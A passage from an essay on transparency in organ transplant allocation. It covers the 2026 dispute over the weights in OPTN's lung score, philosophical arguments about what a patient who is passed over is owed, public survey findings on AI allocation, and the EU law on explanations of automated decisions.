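OPTN drew on surveys to choose the original weights. Patients, doctors and members of the public compared attributes in pairs and said how much more important one was than the other. Analysts turned those answers into weights using the analytic hierarchy process. If people consistently judge urgency two and a half times as important as efficiency, for example, their weights should be in the ratio 25 to 10. These surveys asked about attributes, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have participants choose between whole patients.

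The committee used simulations as well as the survey's answers, as *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) describes. Researchers simulated how different sets of weights would affect deaths, travel distances and access for various groups. Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so they trained a machine learning model to predict the results from the weights. An optimisation program could then search for weights that met a stated goal, such as the fewest deaths without longer journeys. Committee members looked at the trade-offs and adjusted the goals.

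In the article on justifiability, Babic and colleagues describe a case, loosely based on this work, in which a black box decides who gets an organ. But the score that ranks patients is a public sum, and only the search that helped to produce its weights is hard to follow. A patient can read that efficiency once counted for 10% of her score, but the committee chose that weight partly because of its effects in simulations, not only as a public judgment of how much efficiency should count. As Selbst and Barocas warned, she can follow the formula without learning why its numbers are what they are.

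Half of the original points also depended on two survival forecasts. Like the life years in B's letter, these forecasts come from their own statistical models.

### A public dispute over five points

The lung allocation weights changed in 2026 because of how coordinators were using the ranking, not because of a new survey. Coordinators sometimes save time by skipping patients at the top of the ranking, which HRSA calls allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA reported that this practice had increased for lungs at about the time the composite score was introduced. On 20 November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of efficiency from 10% to 15%, hoping that shorter journeys would make the ranking easier to follow. Every other weight was multiplied by 85/90, so survival on the waiting list received 23.6111% of the points without anyone having judged that it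 deserved that share.

A small change in weights can reverse a decision. Suppose patient P leads patient Q by a total of 3 points on everything except efficiency, but Q's hospital is closer, which gives Q an additional quarter of the available efficiency points. Under the old weights, Q gains 2.5 points for distance and P wins by 0.5. Under the new weights, P's lead shrinks to 2.83 points and Q gains 3.75 for distance, so Q wins. The board also replaced the distance scale, so the effect on real patients could be larger or smaller.

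Opponents could see exactly what the board had changed. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient organisation, complained in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board had taken points from height, antibodies and blood group and given them to efficiency. OPTN's own lung committee had voted unanimously against the change. Several people who commented on HRSA's proposal in June 2026 named the five points, and some cited research by Valapour and colleagues showing that hard-to-match patients on the West Coast already had fewer donors within effective reach. Commenters also said early modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk candidates.

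Because the formula was readable, critics could object to it precisely, but they had no power over the outcome. The new weights took effect in May 2026, while public comment on the policy was open until 3 July (HRSA, 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation had asked in February why the board had overruled its experts. At a June board meeting, one member asked for figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ so that she could judge the lung change, but staff were still developing them (OPTN, 2026).

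HRSA's figures also make its case for the change look stronger than it is. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* acknowledges that out-of-sequence allocation affects all types of organ. Kidneys have never been allocated by continuous distribution, so something other than the lung score must explain at least part of the increase. HRSA does not expect the new weights to end out-of-sequence allocation.

Plans to allocate kidneys by continuous distribution are on hold. In July 2025, HRSA told OPTN to pause all new work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, and the kidney committee suspended its projects "until further notice". OPTN said the following month that continuous distribution could still go ahead eventually. An August update from HRSA (2026) did not report an end to the pause or a final decision on lungs, and the board was due to meet at the end of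 September. American kidney patients remain under the older rules, which base much of a patient's priority on waiting time.

When coordinators skip the ranking, the formula cannot explain who received the kidney. If a hospital passes over a patient for someone ranked far below her because a coordinator was short of time, a letter about her score does not give her the real reason. Pollack and colleagues cite several studies that found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence. Examining the published weights would not reveal those differences, because the weights did not determine who got the kidneys.

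### What is known about the lung score's effects

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, review early national and multicentre analyses of the lung score that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But disparities persist for patients with blood group O and for highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies rule out most donors.

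An error in the score had already put patients with blood group O at a disadvantage. They can receive lungs only from O donors, whose lungs can also go to patients in other groups. The original formula gave them some points for this, but early monitoring showed that they were getting fewer transplants than before. OPTN raised the points for group O in September 2023, six months after the score came into use. This correction came far sooner than those to the kidney and liver formulas, mainly because OPTN had planned to compare outcomes from the start.

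The biological attributes are medical, but they correlate with sex and race. Women are shorter on average and more often have antibodies from pregnancy, so they probably gain more than men from the points for height and antibodies. Blood group O is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. Cutting the biology share from 15 to about 14.2 points might therefore hurt women and some minority patients slightly. A reader can work out the likely direction of this effect from the table of weights, but only outcome data can show whether it occurred and how much it mattered.

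### Which faults people could read

The cases differ in how much a reader could learn from the formula alone:

| Formula | Who lost | What the formula showed | What people needed beyond it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR with race | Black kidney patients | The race multiplier itself | Agreement that it was wrong | More than 20 years |
| Waiting time from listing | Patients referred late, often Black | That late listing cost time | Data on who was listed late | 16 years from the 1998 study |
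| MELD | Women | A weight for creatinine | Physiology and outcome data | 21 years |
| Transplant Benefit Score | Younger liver patients | The five-year limit | Modelling of its effect by age | First criticised after 5 years |
| Stanford's formula | Residents | Age points and no item for exposure | Knowledge of residents' work | Days |
| Cost algorithm | Black patients | Nothing, unless the target was public | Separate data on health | Retrained with the researchers |
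| Lung score | Blood group O | Points for blood group | Transplant rates by group | 6 months |

People could have found the race multiplier and Stanford's missing item by reading the formulas. In the other cases, the formula gave at most a clue, and somebody had to count who received organs or care. Even at Stanford, the residents started from the list of names. Counting results works equally well for a deep network, so how most of these faults were found gives little support to the claim that finding unfairness requires named features.

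Named features did help people say what was wrong and replace it. OPTN could delete a multiplier, change a starting date or add points for one blood group, and state each change in a sentence. The manufacturer of the cost algorithm also fixed it, by changing its target, but patients had no comparable way to check the change.

Primc (2026) argues in *Beyond generic principles* that tools that explain a single prediction may leave the ranking of patients obscure, so a hospital could explain every patient's forecast and still be unable to audit the allocation. When the formula is a public sum, an auditor can recompute the whole ranking. Primc also notes that machine learning systems for transplantation are mostly still in research or pilot projects. Deep networks therefore have almost no record in this field, while the readable formulas have a long record of known faults. Nobody can yet say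 from experience which would have been better for patients, and neither record includes faults that no one has noticed.

Some developers now compare a new formula with the existing rules before it is used on patients. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposed heart score with nine inputs, five laboratory tests and four devices that keep patients alive. Grace Lyden and colleagues tested it on the registry's records of 45,530 donor hearts. The score ranked patients by risk more accurately than the current six categories, scoring 0.807 against 0.693 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the patients the new score put at the top of the list for each heart, 15.7% would have died within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% of those the current rules put there. These figures are for all patients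 together, and the revision of MELD shows that such figures can barely change even when a score changes for women. Researchers could run the same test separately by sex, race and age before any hospital used the score.

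## What a patient who is passed over is owed

The argument for transparency assumes that people whose lives are at stake deserve to know why a decision went against them. Philosophers who accept something like this premise disagree about its basis, and each basis calls for different information. Patient B, who was passed over for a kidney that went to patient A, received a letter listing four features and how much each had counted. Surgeons have to transplant a kidney within a day or two, so A already had it when B read the letter. The letter cannot get B that kidney, so its value to her depends on what else she can do with it.

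### Why anyone might owe her reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a secret and complicated model to score its teachers. The city used the scores in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain them.

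Vredenburgh argues that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell those who make the rules what matters to you. Agency is the ability to adjust your behaviour to the rules to get what you want. Accountability is the ability to find and correct mistakes or unfairness in how others have applied the rules. She thinks the interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot avoid and where others have authority over them. A transplant service is such an institution, because B has no other lawful source of a kidney from a deceased donor.

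Vredenburgh argues that an interest supports a right only if something threatens it, if the proposed protection works better than the alternatives, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. One less burdensome alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness instead of explanations. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Applicants without a lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing, because they could not have learned from a "red" score what went wrong.

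B might also deserve reasons she cannot use. Babic and colleagues suggest that giving a patient a morally sensible account of why she was refused care can show her respect, even if it changes nothing. They add that such accounts can also placate people and suppress criticism, but they do not consider this a good reason to give them.

Norman Daniels and James Sabin came to a similar demand by asking what makes limits on health care legitimate when reasonable people disagree about the principles. Their answer, which they call accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. The institution setting the limits must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. The institution must have a way to hear appeals against decisions and revise policies. And somebody must enforce the other three.

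### What the letter does for B

The letter is most useful for finding errors. B lost by 0.4. If a clerk recorded two drinks a day when she has only one, the correct margin is 0.1 and A still wins. If the clerk also missed a year of her waiting time, the kidney should have gone to her. She can check both entries from her own knowledge and have them corrected before the next kidney arrives, though she cannot check the forecast of her life years that way.

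The letter is less useful for B's agency than it looks. Drinking is the only one of the four features she can easily change, and she might still lose to her next rival if she stopped. Her score would then be 2.6. A patient who does not drink, has no dependents, would gain 20 years of life and has waited four years would score 2.8. Vredenburgh argues that to plan, people need to know what generally brings about an outcome, not only how one decision was made. B would learn more from being told how long patients with a score of 2.6 usually wait for a kidney. The hospital could get that figure from its records of past patients, and it could do the same if a deep network produced the scores.

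For representation and accountability, Vredenburgh wants a "rule-based normative explanation", which states the rule and the main reasons for it. She gives the example of an employer who rejects applicants with poor credit scores. An applicant who knows only that her credit score counted against her may not realise that the employer used it to judge whether she was trustworthy, so she cannot object that it is a bad guide to that. B's letter likewise states that each daily drink counted 0.3 but gives no reason for counting drinks at all.

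The hospital could add a reason, for example that it counts drinking because of the risk to the new kidney. B could then ask for evidence that two drinks a day affect that risk. But if the weights came from a survey, the hospital might not be able to give a reason honestly, because respondents can count drinking for different reasons, as Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did.

B also cannot tell from a single letter whether the hospital treats patients like her worse than others. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts who would collect many cases, look for patterns and help individuals complain. She compares them to the caseworkers who guide people through the welfare system. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert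 with several hundred letters like B's could notice that one group kept losing on waiting time.

Vredenburgh points out that an explanation is useless for overturning a decision if there is no process of appeal. In the American dispute over the lung score, OPTN published its decision, as Daniels and Sabin require, but opponents had no effective way to appeal.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

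Babic and colleagues think that the demand for explanation is mistaken, and that what matters to people like B is a right to a justification. They rely on the difference between a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease, and he donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

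Babic and colleagues model the review of decisions on an appeals court. In American federal courts, the appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, she reviews the reasons in his written opinion and does not investigate his motives. He may not know them himself, since people are often wrong about why they act. Babic and colleagues conclude that we already judge decisions by the quality of the reasons for them, without opening the "black box" of the judge's mind.

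They apply this to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. As explained earlier, LIME and SHAP would not give him the algorithm's motivating reasons. They would not give him good normative reasons either, because a method for approximating a model does not track moral considerations. Tom needs a moral argument that covers how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how long he would live compared with other patients. It might also include a commitment that his race and religion should not affect the decision, whatever the consequences.

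To show that a decision can fail this test, they imagine a queue of 100 patients. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The other fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this order, and we can say so without examining the algorithm.

Babic and colleagues also deny that trust depends on understanding. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because it passed trials and regulators approved it, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for organ queues that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who learned how this algorithm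 worked would trust it less. They conclude that if a model is reliable and justifiable, "it can be trusted even if it cannot be ...".

They do not think that every automated decision needs a justification. A firm that trades shares thousands of times a day, for example, need not justify each trade. But they count scarce medical care among the clearest cases in which a person might claim a justification as a right. Like Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, they think that the hospital owes B some kind of reason.

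Their objection also applies less to readable models than their conclusion suggests. They write that explanation and justification are "less of a concern" when a very simple model makes the predictions, such as one that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) raises the related doubt that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Extracting an explanation from a weighted sum is easy, and the difficulty is in defending the weights.

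Here Babic and colleagues do object to the survey method, arguing that a computer can find out what most people believe is right, but that this does not settle what is right. Slavery was wrong however many people supported it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that they treat moral judgments only as evidence and would correct them before using them. That answers the charge of majority rule, but the hospital still has to justify the weight for drinking to B, who could reasonably reject a letter saying only that most people in a survey agreed with it.

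### Whether anyone can check a decision without knowing what drove it

The red sports car example shows that a transparent rule can be a bad one. But people in the example can read the rule, so they rightly stop trusting the algorithm. If the same rule were in an opaque model, somebody would have to infer it from the results.

Suppose that patients have a 20% chance of getting a kidney in a given year, that the rule lowers this to 18% for owners of red sports cars, and that one patient in a hundred owns one. To have a four in five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,000 owners, and therefore the records of about 300,000 patients, more than three times the number on the American kidney waiting list. If they could run the model themselves, they could change the car in one patient's file and see whether her score changed. With either method, they would have to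 think of checking whether cars mattered.

Tom's case raises the same problem. Babic and colleagues think a lottery is ordinarily the wrong way to allocate organs, but they accept that someone could try to defend even his queue if a fair lottery had produced it. So whether a ranking is justified can depend on how it was produced. The results alone rule out a lottery in Tom's case, because a fair one would put all fifty white patients first only about once in 10^29 attempts. Most real cases would be less extreme. If white patients held 28 of the first fifty places, the results would prove very little, because a fair lottery gives them at least that many about one time in six. An algorithm that slightly favoured white patients could produce the same list.

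Babic and colleagues include a commitment that race should never enter the decision in a possible justification for Tom. This commitment is even harder to check from outside, because it concerns what the model uses, not who gets the kidneys. To keep it, the hospital would have to know something about which factors affected the algorithm's output.

The comparison with an appeals court also leaves out that the court relies on the trial judge's public opinion, which lawyers can hold him to in the next similar case. A hospital's justification for an opaque network's choice does not bind the network. Two of the four features in B's case favour A and two favour B. The hospital can cite the extra years of life if the network picks A, or B's longer wait and her dependent if it picks B. These are all good normative reasons, so the hospital could justify either choice, and its justification would read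 the same whether the network had weighed the four features sensibly or ignored them all.

Babic and colleagues partly recognise this. They describe an institution that treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that the result is racially unbalanced, and switches to treating the poorest. They think the institution should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it, even if the final totals look fair. If an opaque model made such a switch, people could notice only if they knew which rule it had been following.

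Their best answer is that institutions can test a model over many decisions, as regulators test a drug. Such testing is good at finding large, expected faults, such as a big gap between racial groups, but bad at finding small or unexpected ones. It also gives an individual patient no way to tell whether the stated justification had anything to do with her case.

Vredenburgh avoids most of these problems, though she agrees that people seldom need to know a decision-maker's motivating reasons. She describes an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in some fortnights and a lot in others. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without learning more about how officials had produced their own notices,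 but they did need to know the rule the system really used. Vredenburgh's normative explanation therefore ties the reason to a rule. B's letter gives her only the rule, and a justification written for an opaque network would leave the rule out.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which govern what the decision-makers take into account and how well founded their beliefs are. Using an opaque system can violate these duties. On this view, a hospital that cannot tell what its network responds to may wrong B even if A was the right choice and B never asks why. Named features help the hospital meet its duties because it knows what it is considering. An opaque forecast of life years inside the score is more troubling, though less so if the hospital has compared past forecasts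 with how long patients lived.

### The defence of accurate black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it matters more to patients that something works than that their doctor knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Less accurate models put patients at risk. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for that risk.

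Suppose a transplant service replaces an opaque forecast of survival with a readable but less accurate one, and the change reduces survival by an average of a tenth of a year per transplant. Over 10,000 transplants, patients would lose 1,000 years of life. They would be able to follow the calculation, though many of them might never read it.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, give London three replies. Doctors may refuse to use a system they do not understand, in which case its accuracy helps nobody. Even if they use it, more accurate predictions may not make patients healthier, because health also depends on how doctors and patients respond to the predictions. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque. Finally, choosing an interpretable system may sacrifice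 little or no accuracy, as Rudin argues.

The first two replies apply to a surgeon who consults a model and can ignore it. They are weaker where a hospital allocates kidneys by score, because no one then has to persuade a doctor in each case. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could benefit patients greatly and object only to giving accuracy priority in every case.

Defenders of feature-based models can also reply that London's argument applies to forecasts of life years but not to how much each feature should count. Patients can report whether aspirin relieved their pain, and a hospital can observe whether a patient lived for ten years after a transplant. But nothing that happens after the transplant will show whether a year of waiting should have counted 0.2 or 0.3. A deep network might predict a surgeon's choices better than a weighted sum does, although it did not in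 the experiments with four or five features, but better prediction would not make its choices better than hers.

A hospital could accept both this reply and London's argument by using the most accurate forecast available, opaque or not, and entering the result in a readable sum. B could not follow how the medical model arrived at ten years, but the hospital could tell her how accurate its forecasts had been for similar patients. She could also see how much weight the ten years had received and dispute that weight. This arrangement would not provide all the benefits claimed for transparency, since a fault inside the forecast would be as hard for her to find as the penalty for sports cars.

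### What people say they want

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) asked members of the British public what they value in whoever allocates livers. They recruited 200 people online and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. The remaining 172 each divided 100 points among five characteristics. Accuracy received the most points, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. The order was the same when the researchers counted how often people had put each characteristic first or last. Julian Savulescu co-wrote both this survey and the article that argues for justification over explanation.

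The result suggests that people would give up some interpretability for accuracy, but they may still think patients are owed reasons. Points given to one characteristic had to come from another, so interpretability could rank fourth and still matter to everyone. Participants also answered as members of the public, not as patients who had just been passed over for a liver. Impartiality, which ranked second, is hard to confirm when nobody can follow the decision-maker's reasoning. The researchers call the study a pilot and think it recorded intuitive responses more than considered opinions.

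Other answers were more mixed. Most participants (69.2%) found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3% for medicine in general. The researchers deliberately didn't ask them to compare AI with a human decision-maker, because earlier studies had found that people tend to prefer humans. They acknowledge that this choice may have made the answers more favourable to AI. While 82% expected AI to be less biased than people, 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. Fear of dehumanisation predicted opposition to AI more strongly than views about bias or nuance did. Most participants (87.2%) wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI.

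These answers bear on whether B's letter would show her respect. A patient who fears being reduced to a number may not be reassured by a letter that gives her four numbers. People's wish for a committee that can overrule the AI suggests that they want someone to be able to hear what the list of features left out.

Of the participants, 10.5% agreed that they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used to allocate livers. The researchers note that a 10% fall in donation would be serious, though some of these people might not have donated anyway. Hospitals would have to weigh such a loss against any gain in accuracy.

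Hatherley and colleagues cite a study with results consistent with the ranking. Members of two citizens' juries were less likely to value interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

People may also overestimate what a clear model would do for them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The models made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether they displayed their weights. Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the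 extra information overloaded them.

This counts against relying on a surgeon to catch the model's errors simply because she can see its weights. It applies less to B, who has a strong reason to check a few facts about her own life. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Daehwan Ahn and colleagues found that showing people how a model worked did not reliably increase their trust in it, while telling them how its predictions had turned out did more to increase trust. B might have more confidence in the hospital if it published how long its patients had lived.

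### What European law requires

European law gives people some right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what that explanation must contain. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her unable to pay. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

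The agency also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to her rejection. The Austrian court therefore asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check what the agency had told her. The court's appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value.

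The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The right is meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which corresponds to Vredenburgh's accountability. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

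B's letter would probably meet this standard, because it puts a short formula into words and applies it to her, but a letter that also had to list dozens of interaction terms probably would not. A justification in Babic and colleagues' sense would also fall short if it were unconnected to the procedure actually applied. But a hospital with a deep network could rerun it with some of B's data changed and report the result, so the judgment does not require named features with weights.

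The letter itself has a legal problem, because it tells B that the other patient, A, does not drink and is likely to live longer than she is. In a small town, B might work out who A is, and the GDPR protects A's data too. Where an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, the Court requires the organisation to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The hospital could avoid the problem by comparing B's score with the lowest score among patients who received a kidney that year, without describing the patient who had it.

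These rights cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court interprets this condition broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in a 2023 case, SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on the score. The rights would very likely apply if a hospital always gave the kidney to the patient with the higher score, but they might not if a surgeon looked at the score and then decided for herself.

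Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, a list that includes systems public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential services, among them healthcare. B was already eligible for a kidney and was passed over in a choice between eligible patients, so a hospital could argue that its system is not on the list.

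It could also argue that its formula is not AI. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a weighted sum might fall outside it if a committee had chosen the weights. The Act would be more likely to apply if a computer had learned them from survey answers.

It is uncertain, too, when patients can rely on Article 86. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may formally have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a hospital could argue that Article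 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until then, a patient in the European Union who wants to know why she was passed over has a stronger claim under the GDPR.
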